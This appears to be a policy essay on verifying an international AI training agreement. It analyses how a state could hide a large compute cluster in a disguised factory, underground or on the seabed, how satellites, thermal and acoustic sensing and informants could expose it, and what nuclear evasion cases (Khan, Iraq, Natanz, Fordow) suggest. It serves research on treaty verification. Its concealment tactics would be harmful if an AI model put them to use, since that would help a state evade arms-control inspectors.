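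Some states design chips but have them made abroad. Such a state could hide a flaw in the design, and the foreign manufacturer might reproduce it without noticing. But the manufacturer would still know how many chips it had made, so the state could weaken the chips' safeguards more easily than it could hide how many were produced.

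## A hidden state data centre, on land or under the sea

A government that has kept chips off its list still needs somewhere to run them. Suppose it wants a covert site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, enough to perform 10^27 FLOP in about 290 days.

If each H100 and its share of the server draws about 1.2 kW, the site would draw 120 MW, or perhaps 130 MW with cooling. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) puts the total nearer 150 MW, including network switches, and gives 200 MW as a high figure for newer, denser chips.

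But newer chips also do more work per watt. According to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, a profile of one American data centre, Google runs about 199,000 H100-equivalents there on 237 MW. Epoch AI projects 904,000 on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. At that efficiency, 100,000 H100-equivalents would need only 44 MW before cooling. If a state could not get the newest chips, its power needs would stay closer to the higher figures.

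Almost all of this power turns into heat, which has to leave the site. The state also has to construct or convert a building, bring in thousands of servers and employ people to run them. Any of these can reveal the site.

### What satellites can see

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes how to recognise a data centre in an image where each pixel covers half a metre of ground. The main hall is usually the largest building and often has a pale, flat roof. Backup generators stand beside it in rows. Cooling towers have large round fans on top, and a substation has transformers and steel frames.

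Analysts can estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment. For xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, Epoch AI's method gives 200 to 500 MW, and the published capacity is 300 MW. The estimate is accurate enough to tell a very large site from a small one, but not to count the chips inside.

Satellites are better at following construction. The developer Khazna is building a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, close in size to the hypothetical covert site. Fenced construction yards were visible there in May 2024, five months before Khazna announced the project. In April 2025 the company said the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows the foundations still unfinished. A data centre usually takes 18 to 30 months from concept to opening, so satellites have many chances to photograph the work.

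But in both cases the analyst knew where to look. The Federation of American Scientists considers such images poorly suited to finding unknown data centres, because the buildings may look too ordinary. Automated searches are still mostly an idea.

Even data centres that nobody is hiding can be hard to find. Epoch AI searched for large sites and located only 15% of the world's leading AI chips. In 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters*, Epoch AI says that no news, rumours or databases mention some data centres.

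Documents often reveal more than images. TweakTown's *Chinese AI companies plan new facility in China* reports that Bloomberg used investment approvals, tenders and company filings to uncover plans for more than 115,000 Nvidia chips in western China, most of them in a single compound. A government could classify such documents for a secret project of the same size.

### Detection by size

Koopmanschap and Barten compare sites of different sizes mainly by their cooling equipment, since that is what distinguishes a data centre from other buildings.

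| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Where similar equipment is found | Finding an undisguised site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly on much larger buildings | Mostly possible |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | Much harder |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of American commercial buildings | Infeasible from the outside |

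A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents can fit in about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of cooling towers on such a small building is suspicious.

A state could hide its 10,000 chips in one corner of a big factory or hospital complex, since the same statistics show that 43% of buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. This would work less well for 100,000 chips. At the same density they would fit in about 20,000 square metres, but they would need ten times as much cooling, which is a lot even for a large building.

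Electricity use is a weaker clue. A data centre training a model draws nearly the same power day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. But smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. The United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, with an average capacity of 75 MW. Verifiers would need further evidence to tell a data centre from these other sites, and they could not count on a hostile government to share its grid records.

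Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if the state disguises its site, nobody can rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They estimate that around a million chips worldwide can't be traced to an owner, and they use that number as a rough upper limit on any hidden cluster. A million chips is enough for ten sites like the hypothetical one.

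### The evidence for the 10-megawatt threshold

The claim that satellites can reliably detect sites above 10 MW rests largely on one program. Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025) sorts satellite images into data centres and other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that level, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

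Four misses are too few to locate a threshold. The sample had no site between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program might work well at 5 MW or fail at 9.

The perfect score above 10 MW is also hard to interpret, because Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many large sites the sample contained. If there were 20, a program that misses one large site in eight would still have a 7% chance of finding them all. They don't report false alarms either. If analysts ran the program on a million buildings and it wrongly flagged 1% of them, they would have 10,000 buildings to investigate, perhaps to find a single covert site.

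Such a sample also contains only sites that somebody already knew about, so the result is weak evidence about sites that a government has disguised. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the threshold comes from a single analysis of public data, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Their finding is compatible with the scepticism of the Federation of American Scientists, because recognising a large data centre in a picture is easier than finding one among all the other large buildings in a country. The 10 MW threshold is therefore better evidence of what analysts can confirm after a tip than of what they can find without one.

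The threshold also depends on power, not computing, so better chips will let an evader hide more compute below it. At the efficiency Epoch AI projects for Google's Omaha site in 2028, 10 MW could run about 23,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 8,000 at the site's current efficiency.

### Disguised and underground sites

Disguising a data centre as an ordinary industrial building is probably the easiest way to hide it, according to Teague and colleagues. Its construction, deliveries and staff would attract little attention. An old smelter would be a good choice, because it already has a large power connection and neighbours expect it to give off heat.

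The shipments would be easy to spread out. At eight per server, 100,000 H100s fill 12,500 servers. Assuming a lorry carries 100 servers, that means 125 deliveries, or about one every three days for a year. Cooling equipment and transformers would add more deliveries, but a factory needs those too.

Heat may still expose the disguise. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, takes thermal images with 3.5-metre pixels. The Federation of American Scientists expects it could show heat from a data centre's roof, chillers and substation. To distinguish this heat from a working smelter's, analysts would have to look for other signs, such as a plant that receives no ore and ships no metal. Drones and aircraft could take sharper pictures than satellites, but a state can close its airspace to them.

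An underground site hides the halls completely. A state could build it in a mine or cavern, pass off the excavation as mining or civil works, and generate power off the grid. Signs of digging don't show what the space is for. Webster speculates in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that a large Chinese military complex could conceal an AI data centre, but acknowledges that there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there.

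The heat still has to come out, but a river can carry it away. The water needed is:

flow = heat ÷ (4.18 million joules per cubic metre per °C × warming)

Removing 150 MW of heat with water that warms by 10 °C takes about 3.6 cubic metres of water a second. If that water returns to a river with a flow of 1,000 cubic metres a second, it warms the river by only about 0.04 °C. A hydroelectric dam could therefore provide both power and cooling, without cooling towers that would be visible in satellite images.

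### A data centre on the seabed

An underwater data centre consists of sealed steel capsules on the seabed, with a cable to the shore for power and data. Seawater removes the heat. Microsoft tested a capsule with 864 servers off Orkney, Scotland, from 2018 to 2020, but gave up the idea in 2024.

The Chinese company Highlander runs the only commercial underwater data centres. Its newest, off Shanghai, is only partly submerged and was drawing 2.3 MW in May 2026. Teague and colleagues assume that the hypothetical site would have 75 to 100 capsules of 2 MW each, spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares. It would need at least 65 times as much power as the Shanghai site was drawing.

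They find that powering and cooling the site is feasible. Undersea cables routinely carry more than a gigawatt, several times what the site needs. In an earlier Microsoft test off California, cooling used only 3% of the capsule's power.

The main obstacle to an undersea data centre is maintenance. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If faults rose in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 would stop about every half hour. On land, a technician can often fix a fault by replugging a network part or cleaning an optical fibre. Nobody can make these repairs inside a sealed capsule until a ship has lifted it out of the water.

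In Microsoft's undersea trial off Orkney, less than 1% of the servers failed, about an eighth of the rate on land, probably because the capsule contained dry nitrogen and no people. But those servers had no GPUs, and nitrogen does not prevent the faults in optical connections that often stop AI training. A state could install many spare chips and connections, which would take money and time. Teague and colleagues conclude that this would make sense only for a state that cares more about secrecy than efficiency.

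Once the site is running, it would be hard to detect by its heat. The warming of the surface water is roughly:

warming = heat ÷ (heat capacity of seawater × current speed × width of site × depth of mixing)

An undersea data centre that releases 200 MW of heat across a site 100 metres wide would warm the sea surface by 0.3 °C in a current of 0.17 metres a second, if the heat mixes through 10 metres of water. This assumes that seawater absorbs about 4 million joules per cubic metre for each degree of warming. The increase is within the surface's natural temperature variation, and most open coastal waters move faster, so they would warm less. In nearly still water, the warming could reach 0.7 °C, or 2.4 °C in summer, when only the upper layer mixes. A state would therefore avoid lakes and sheltered bays, although they look like easier places to build in secret.

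Sound is slightly more useful. Transformers hum at 100 or 120 hertz, twice the frequency of the power supply. Teague and colleagues estimate that a listening device could pick up this hum from 5 to 20 km away. A country's territorial waters extend about 22 km from its coast, so the device would usually have to be inside them. It would also pick up ships, wind farms and pumping stations that hum at the same frequency. A small underwater robot with sonar could survey the seabed and confirm whether a data centre is there, but the host might hear the robot.

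An agreement could allow the parties to install underwater microphones or survey one another's coasts with robots. A state that refused would attract suspicion, though its reason might be to hide its submarines rather than a data centre.

### Shipyards and cable ships

An underwater site is easiest to detect during construction. Its capsules have to withstand pressure for years, and only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which require similar skills. Teague and colleagues assume that 20 to 30 shipyards worldwide could make the capsules. Satellites already monitor work at such yards, so analysts might notice an order for 75 to 100 capsules.

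Laying the power cable could also expose an undersea data centre. About 60 ships in the world can lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle heavy power cables. Commercial ships broadcast their positions, and if one switches off its transmitter, radar satellites can still find it, even at night or through cloud.

This surveillance fails if the state lays the cable before the agreement begins or disguises it as part of an offshore wind farm. A company that already builds commercial underwater data centres would also have an excuse to order capsules. But repairs would bring ships back to the same spot repeatedly, giving analysts more chances to notice the site.

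The state would also have put its most valuable computers somewhere hard to guard. Loudspeakers tuned to the right frequency can disrupt hard drives under water. The explosions that damaged the Nord Stream gas pipelines in 2022 showed that an attacker can strike large undersea structures and remain hard to identify.

| Site | During construction | In operation | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised as a factory | Deliveries and building work look ordinary | Needs an excuse for its power use and heat | Easy |
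| Underground | Digging is visible but can pass for mining | Power supply and waste heat may expose it | Fairly easy |
| Under the sea | Shipyards and cable ships may expose it | Very hard to detect | Very hard, with frequent visits by ships |

Teague and colleagues consider the underwater route much harder than either kind of land site. Their ranking is a judgement, since they examined the land sites only briefly, but I find it convincing because of the maintenance problem alone, and a state that can use a factory or a mine has little reason to build under the sea.

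### How large a covert Chinese project could be

A state might hide more than 100,000 H100-equivalents. The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, examined this possibility for *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development. One branch includes a secret Chinese project under a hydroelectric dam. The group estimates a less than 10% chance that such a project would stay undetected and progress fast enough to win.

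Its estimate of the project's size starts with how much compute China could divert. If China began a competent effort a year before the agreement, the group thinks it could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This 80% interval assumes that the United States carries out the plan well. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million. The branch with the secret project assumes about 500,000.

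A reader of the scenario quoted a higher number, a median of 1.5 million. One of the writers did not dispute this number but replied that it does not yet account for detection. One number may therefore describe what China could divert, and the other what the project has in one version of the story. Both are within the range.

The group expects the secret project to fail because it would have so little compute. About half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents would go to AI research, 200 times the project's 500,000. Better algorithms could narrow the gap if they leaked to the project. The plan therefore tightly limits research on algorithms and lets declared developers advance mainly by adding chips, which cannot leak as ideas can.

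This reasoning is about who wins a race, so it is much less reassuring for an agreement that bans large training runs. The honest parties have stopped such runs, so a cheat doesn't need to keep up with anyone. With 500,000 H100-equivalents, it could complete a 10^27 FLOP training run in about 58 days.

One reader objects that slowing the United States could be a goal in itself. China might then gain by signing the agreement and cheating, even if its secret project never won. The objection is fair, but discovery would probably end both the agreement and the American slowdown, so China would still have to weigh the chance of getting caught.

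The estimate also depends heavily on judgement. The group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and it remains quite uncertain. It expects detection to improve, partly through better lie detectors, and is very confident that no secret project would exist in the scenario by 2040. Nobody can yet know whether lie detectors will become that good.

### How long the staff can keep a secret

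People are a danger to every kind of site, because builders, technicians and researchers have to know at least part of the secret. Suppose 500 people know what the site is for, and each has a 0.5% chance of telling a foreign verifier in any year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them talks within a year is:

1 − (1 − 0.005)^500 ≈ 92%

A state can use secrecy laws, surveillance and threats against families to make people much less likely to talk. If it cuts each person's chance of talking to 0.05% a year, the chance that at least one of them talks falls to 22% a year. Over three years, roughly long enough to build the site and finish a long training run, that chance rises to 53%.

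All these inputs are invented, since nobody has measured how often people betray secret AI projects. The calculation still shows how much the risk of exposure depends on the individual rate. The same 500 people are almost certain to expose a project within three years at the higher rate, but have only about an even chance of doing so at the lower one.

The assumption of independence probably makes the first result too high. The staff work for the same government, under the same guards, so their loyalty may rise or fall together. Suppose a verifier thinks security is equally likely to be strict, with a 0.05% chance of a leak per person, or lax, with a 0.95% chance. The average is still 0.5% per person, but the chance of a leak from the whole staff is 22% under strict security and 99% under lax security, so the overall chance is only about 61%.

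A tip must also reach the verifier and seem credible. If only one in four does, the original 92% falls to 47%. A state can also limit how many people understand the project. If 450 of the 500 believe they are working on weather forecasts, only 50 can reveal its purpose, and the yearly chance at the original rate is again 22%. The other 450 could still mention a large, secret computer centre, which might be enough to prompt an inspection.

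Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors interview staff rather than only waiting for them to come forward, because inconsistent answers may reveal a violation. Interviews work less well if the staff can lie convincingly.

Spies may also become more important. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, predicts that AI will flood the world with false information and make electronic communication less secure, which would make human sources more valuable. It also warns that counterintelligence services could use AI to predict where foreign officers will operate. A state with a secret data centre would have plenty of computing power for that.

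### Why MIRI would track chips first

MIRI's researchers prioritise chip tracking over searching for data centres because a state that already has the chips can keep its sites small. With 100,000 chips, it could build 20 sites of 5,000, the size that Scher and Thiergart think a state could hide. It could connect them with its own optical fibre, so it would lose less efficiency than a company that trains over the internet. Satellites would have to find 20 small buildings instead of one large one, although more people would know the secret. The split would make no difference to chip accounting, because 100,000 chips would be missing either way.

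Better algorithms also weaken the search for sites more than they weaken chip tracking, because they allow the sites to be smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten find that tracking does not stop working at any particular cluster size, though thefts become harder to prevent when a thief needs fewer chips.

MIRI's argument is strongest for a state that imports its chips. If a country has 200,000 H100-equivalents and hides 100,000 of them, foreign sellers' records will show a large gap. China has about 1.8 million within its borders, so hiding 100,000 would conceal only about 5.6% of the total. The range of Epoch AI's smuggling estimate is 13 times as wide as the 100,000 hidden.

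Secret output from a state's own factories would weaken the argument further. Without inspectors in those factories, verifiers would have to go back to looking for the sites. Satellites, informants and spies do not depend on the state's production records and can provide the first sign that those records are false, as they sometimes did with hidden nuclear plants.

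## The Khan network, Iraq and Iran as precedents for evasion

Private traders and governments have tried to hide nuclear work from inspectors, and investigators later reconstructed several of these attempts in detail. A. Q. Khan's supply network resembles a chip-smuggling ring. Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991 and Iran's sites at Natanz and Fordow are closer to a covert state data centre.

The Khan network, Iraq and Iran cases all involved enriching uranium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors use fuel with up to 5%, and a bomb usually needs about 90%. The most common method feeds uranium hexafluoride gas (UF6) into centrifuges, cylinders that spin fast enough to separate the lighter uranium-235 from the heavier form. A plant needs thousands of them. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without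 nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the IAEA, whose inspectors check the declarations.

### Khan's middlemen and workshops

Khan directed Pakistan's nuclear programme for 25 years, according to an official British inquiry that The Independent reprinted in part. He also sold enrichment technology to Iran and Libya through a loose group of engineers and traders. Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004) published a detailed account of the group, but it relies heavily on one member, Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who had reason to play down his own role.

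Libya approached Khan in 1997 and eventually ordered a plant with 10,000 centrifuges. *AQ Khan Redux*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, estimates that the network had to buy or make about a million parts for it. Dawn's *Khan network supplied N-parts made in Europe, Southeast Asia* reports that about half a dozen workshops in several countries did the most important work.

Tahir ordered 14 types of aluminium parts from SCOPE, a Malaysian engineering firm with about 30 staff, for 13 million ringgit, about $3.4 million at the time. He said they were for the oil and gas industry. He sent a Swiss engineer, Urs Tinner, to supervise production. Tinner took back each drawing once the part was finished and erased the files from SCOPE's computers, saying he was protecting trade secrets. SCOPE shipped the parts to a trading company in Dubai, and its records contain no mention of Libya.

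The police found that SCOPE's managers did not know what they were making. Malaysia's nuclear experts looked at photographs of the parts and could not confirm that they belonged to a centrifuge, so a customs officer who opened the boxes would have learned little. Chips are easier to control in this respect, because an Nvidia server is easy to recognize even if its buyer lies about what it is for.

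### The seizure of the BBC China

American intelligence learned from an insider what SCOPE was making. In *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (Arms Control Wonk, 2006), the arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis cites a book by the journalist Ron Suskind, according to which American intelligence recruited Tinner in the 1990s and left him in place to identify Khan's customers.

Spy satellites then followed a shipment from Malaysia to Dubai, Frontline/World reports. The network relabelled it "used machinery" there and moved it to the BBC China, a German-owned ship bound for Libya. On 4 October 2003 officials searched the ship in the Italian port of Taranto and seized five containers.

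The parts listed by the Malaysian police total about 25,000, or 2.5% of the million that Libya's plant required. They included casings for 2,208 centrifuges, more than a fifth of the plant's total. Tahir claimed that another supplier's goods on the same ship went through untouched, and that he got another shipment to Libya two weeks later.

The seizure led to a police raid on another part of the network in South Africa and helped persuade Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, to give up his weapons programmes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*.

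Leaving Tinner in place also meant letting the network keep operating. According to Tahir, Khan sent Libya uranium and complete centrifuges by air in 2001 and 2002, when American intelligence had already penetrated the network. An agency that watches chip smugglers to learn who their customers are faces the same problem, because the customers can use the chips while it watches.

### How private the network was

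The middlemen wanted profits, but they depended on a state for their most valuable goods. The aircraft carrying the uranium and centrifuges to Libya left from Pakistan. Tahir also described sending two containers of used Pakistani centrifuges to Iran in the mid-1990s, for which an Iranian paid about $3 million in cash. Khan had met many of his suppliers while buying equipment for Pakistan's own bomb.

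Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, pardoned Khan in return for his cooperation. The authorities also detained several scientists and security officials for questioning, according to NTI, an American nuclear security organisation. This does not prove that the government ordered the sales, but the known customers were governments, and no private group in this case enriched uranium by itself. The network is therefore a good precedent for brokers who supply a state, but a weak one for a company that hides a cluster for its own use.

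### Iraq's undeclared buildings

Davis and Kay estimate in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that Iraq spent $5–10 billion on its secret nuclear programme between 1981 and 1991 and employed about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. Kay led some of the inspections after the Gulf War. Iraq's main enrichment method used magnets to bend beams of uranium ions, separating out the lighter ions, which bend more sharply. Davis and Kay judge that Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb.

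IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq during these years, but their task was to check the material Iraq had declared. Much of the secret work took place in other buildings at Tuwaitha, the nuclear research centre where declared work was also done.

Even the checks on declared material gave limited assurance. Inspectors examined Iraq's highly enriched uranium in November 1990. Iraqi officials later admitted planning to divert all of it after that visit and have it ready for a weapon by April 1991, according to *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*. The war that began in January interrupted the plan.

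The programme stayed secret, which is surprising given that 27,000 people worked on it. Even if each person had only a 0.05% chance of talking in a year, the rate assumed above for a state with strict security, there would have been about 13 leaks a year. Many of the workers probably didn't know what they were building, and foreign governments may have received some tips without recognising their importance.

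After Iraq's defeat, the ceasefire terms required it to accept much more intrusive inspections, which began on 15 May 1991. Iraq first tried to hide the whole programme by stripping equipment from Tuwaitha and Tarmiya, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In June, soldiers denied a second inspection team access to sites. The IAEA reported that Iraq moved equipment even after the chief inspector had ordered everything to stay in place. Photographs strengthened the inspectors' suspicion that this equipment was for enrichment, and they concluded that Iraq had an undeclared programme.

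Iraq declared much more in July but continued to conceal parts of its work on centrifuges and weapon design. Inspectors needed years to uncover the rest, even though they had the backing of the United Nations Security Council and were dealing with a defeated government. Few agreements on AI would give inspectors as much power.

### Why inspectors gained wider access

Iraq had shown that inspectors could do their job correctly and still miss an undeclared programme nearby. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, an agreement that states can add to their existing safeguards agreement. It requires them to declare more of their nuclear activities and lets inspectors visit more places, including undeclared buildings at nuclear sites.

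The IAEA argues that with these powers it could have prevented most of the secret work at Tuwaitha. It also says it would have known more about Iraq's intentions if it had combined a fuller declaration with public sources and information from other governments. This is the agency's own judgement of its reform, and it assumes that Iraq would have accepted the protocol, which states are free to refuse.

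In 2003, Iran argued that it had to allow environmental sampling at a suspected workshop only if it had an Additional Protocol in force. It accepted the protocol that November but had stopped applying it by 2009. Iran denied doing any research on extracting plutonium from spent fuel, but inspectors could confirm this at only two facilities, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009).

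### Natanz

Iran began work on centrifuges in 1985 and bought drawings and sample parts from the Khan network in 1987, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004). It later tested centrifuges in a workshop of the Kalaye Electric Company in Tehran. In 2001 it started building two plants at Natanz, a pilot plant for about 1,000 centrifuges and an underground one for more than 50,000.

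The National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI), an exiled opposition group often credited with discovering the site, described it at a press conference in August 2002. But the United States had reportedly briefed the IAEA on Iran's secret work nearly three months earlier, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2012). Lewis cites a December 2002 report that American analysts had been growing more suspicious for about a year, based on satellite images and information about Iran's purchases. They had also given the IAEA the site's coordinates.

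Lewis thinks someone leaked this intelligence to the NCRI. His evidence is indirect and relies partly on unnamed officials. A leak would fit the fact that the NCRI had the right place but wrongly described the plant as a nuclear fuel factory. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, published satellite photographs that December and identified a probable centrifuge plant.

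Inspectors knew where Natanz was months before they could visit it. The IAEA's director asked Iran about the site in September 2002 and planned to visit in October, but did not get there until February 2003. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), the rules then in force required Iran to provide design information only 180 days before it brought in nuclear material. Building in secret was therefore not in itself a violation. Iran had broken other rules, for instance by not reporting uranium it imported in 1991.

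The most telling physical evidence came from the Kalaye Electric workshop. Iran said it had never tested centrifuges with nuclear material. It kept inspectors from taking samples at the workshop in March 2003, moved the equipment and renovated part of the site. Samples taken in August still contained particles of enriched uranium that did not match anything Iran had declared, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003).

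Iran blamed the contamination on imported parts, but in October it admitted to tests with 1.9 kg of UF6. Months earlier, inspectors had noticed that a cylinder was lighter than it should have been, and Iran had told them the gas had leaked.

### Fordow

Once inspectors were monitoring Natanz, Iran could hardly have made weapons material there without their noticing, and expelling them would itself have been a warning. American officials therefore expected Iran to build a second, secret plant and looked for one, according to the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009). Good monitoring of declared chips, including tamper-evident hardware, could likewise push a state towards a secret site.

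The second plant was in tunnels at Fordow, on a military base near Qom. Only the most senior officials of Iran's atomic agency knew about it, according to the American government's talking points, *Public Points for Qom Disclosure*. Satellites nevertheless detected the digging and were one of several sources of information about the plant, Fox News' *U.S. Officials Found Clues Revealing Iran Nuclear Site* reports.

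The United States, Britain and France secretly watched the site for several years. Officials explained that a tunnel at an early stage could have many uses and they wanted to wait until its purpose was undeniable. In September 2009, after learning that the site had been discovered, Iran told the IAEA that it was building the plant. The three governments then gave the agency a detailed briefing.

Inspectors visited in October and found no centrifuges installed, but room for about 3,000. That many would be too few to fuel a power station, but the American officials said they would be enough for a bomb or two a year.

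Iran said construction began in the second half of 2007. The IAEA had commercial satellite images showing building work between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006, and several governments said design work had begun in 2006. The earlier building work may have had a different purpose, since Iran said the tunnels were originally a wartime shelter.

### How long each project stayed secret

| Project | Start | Public exposure | Time | What exposed it |
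|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan network | 1987, first known sale to Iran | Early 2004, months after the seizure | About 17 years | An informant, with satellites tracking the cargo |
| Iraq's programme | 1981 | June 1991 | 10 years | Inspections after a lost war |
| Iran's centrifuge work | 1985 | August 2002 | 17 years | Satellite images of Natanz and data on purchases |
| Natanz site | 2001 | August 2002 | 1 to 2 years | The same |
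| Fordow site | 2006 | September 2009 | About 3 years | Satellite images and other intelligence |

Foreign intelligence services knew about the Khan network and both Iranian sites before the public did, but they may exaggerate how much they knew. In 2004 George Tenet, the director of the CIA, denied Kay's charge that the programmes in Iran and Libya had surprised the agency. Kay stood by the charge, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Chief Saw No Imminent Threat in Iraq*.

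Iran hid its centrifuge research for much longer than it hid the construction at Natanz and Fordow. Satellites could photograph the excavations at both sites, but not the work inside a Tehran workshop that tested at most 19 centrifuges with uranium. These cases suggest that satellites are more likely to find a large data centre under construction than a small cluster in an existing building.

### Where chips differ from uranium

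A data centre leaves no residue like the particles at Kalaye Electric, so inspectors could not learn what its computers had been doing by sampling the floor. If a state removed the chips and wiped the storage drives before the inspectors arrived, the inspectors would find a building with a lot of power and cooling, which many industries need.

Computing is also hard to observe from outside while it happens. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude that satellites and spies can help one state understand the broad scale of another's computing but are of limited use for checking what the computers do. They expect cooperative checks inside data centres to become workable within a few years if governments make a serious effort.

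*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places large AI clusters between missile silos and biotechnology. A silo is easy to see and has one purpose, whereas the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A cluster is as visible as heavy industry, but the same chips can run a permitted product or a banned training job. Fordow's size helped reveal its purpose because 3,000 centrifuges made no commercial sense, whereas a cluster of 3,000 chips could serve many ordinary businesses.

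Chips are easier to count than uranium. Between November 2008 and October 2009, Iran fed 10,412 kg of uranium hexafluoride into the centrifuges at Natanz, and 9,894 kg came out as product and waste. Most of the remaining 518 kg, about 5% of the total, was still inside the equipment, and the IAEA found the difference consistent with the plant's design. Inspectors can count chips one by one, by serial number. But few people have a reason to own uranium, while businesses and universities all over the world buy AI chips.

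A more serious difference is that a state could finish a training run before inspectors found the data centre. Inspectors reached Natanz and Fordow before either plant had enriched any uranium. A data centre takes 18 to 30 months to build, and 100,000 H100s then need about 290 days to reach 10^27 FLOP, so the run could be finished 28 to 40 months after work starts. By comparison, Fordow became public 33 to 45 months after its design work began.

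The three governments could wait at Fordow because the plant's purpose became clearer as construction advanced. A finished data centre can look the same whether its owner plans to obey the rules or break them. Late discovery is also less useful for AI models. The IAEA could still put Natanz under monitoring after it was discovered, but Daley points out that the developer of a banned model may already have copied it.

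### Projects that nobody found

The record contains only the projects that somebody exposed, so it probably makes detection look faster and more reliable than it is. Iraq's project nearly went unexposed. If Iraq had not invaded Kuwait, there would have been no war and no ceasefire inspections, and it might have had enough material for a bomb by 1993. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium* likewise notes that Iraq expected to produce large amounts of material by the mid-1990s.

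The discovery of Natanz also helped foreign agencies find Fordow, because it gave them a reason to watch Iran closely. They would pay less attention to a government they did not suspect.

Each discovery also gives reason to ask what else is hidden. The IAEA said that Iran's late declaration of Fordow reduced its confidence that there were no other secret plants, and American officials declined to say how many they suspected. The public record would look the same whether the Khan network, Iraq's programme, Natanz and Fordow were the only such projects of their time or four others stayed hidden, so it cannot show what share verifiers eventually found.

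## How proposed agreements divide the work between layers

Negotiators cannot count on verifiers to find every hidden chip, so they have to decide who looks for what and how much hidden compute an agreement can tolerate. In July 2025 Baker and colleagues set out six layers of checks that could serve many agreements. Scher and colleagues published a draft treaty that November that would ban large training runs. Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, would pause such runs and then let them resume under joint supervision.

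### Six layers for checking a state

Baker and colleagues want checks that work even against a state determined to hide its violations. These checks cover only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100s perform about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in six months, so the checks suit a rule with a threshold near 10^25 FLOP better than MIRI's ban, which starts at 10^24.

Inspectors would have four jobs. They would check that a declared model came from the process its developer describes, and that it has the properties the rules require, such as passing a safety test. They would also check that the declared work accounts for all the computing at each known site. Finally, they would make sure that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large, scattered collection of chips.

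| Layer | What it would observe | What has to come first |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The software, models and data on the chip | Secure designs in leading chips, and a way to compare a finished chip with its design |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Taps that both sides trust, and software that can spot undeclared work in the data |
| Analog sensors | Power use and other physical signs | Sensors, tamper-proof server enclosures, and good estimates of what a declared job should need |
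| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff report | Legal protection, including against the informant's own government |
| Interviews | Contradictions between staff members' accounts | Access to staff |
| National intelligence | Human sources, hacked computers, intercepted signals | Little, since the agencies exist |

The sensors help inspectors check what a site declares about its computing. Power meters show roughly how much computing the site did. Inspectors rerun samples of the declared jobs on a small cluster that both sides trust, to see whether they produce the declared results. They then add up the declared jobs and compare the total with what the site could have done.

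The comparison is only as accurate as the estimate of what the chips could do. Suppose inspectors believe that 100,000 H100s can reach at most 40% utilisation, but the owner has found a way to reach 45%. The owner could finish the declared work early and use the remaining time for about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP of secret training a year, 16 times the European Union's threshold. The meters would show nothing unusual, because the chips would be busy all year.

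Baker and colleagues argue that each layer, fully built, could verify compliance by itself. The claim is more plausible for declared sites than for hidden ones. A tap or a power meter monitors only the chips beside it, and a state that makes its own chips could leave out the security features. Against such a state, the most independent evidence about hidden sites would come from the three layers that rely on people.

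Those three are also the closest to ready. Baker and colleagues expect a state could get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress.

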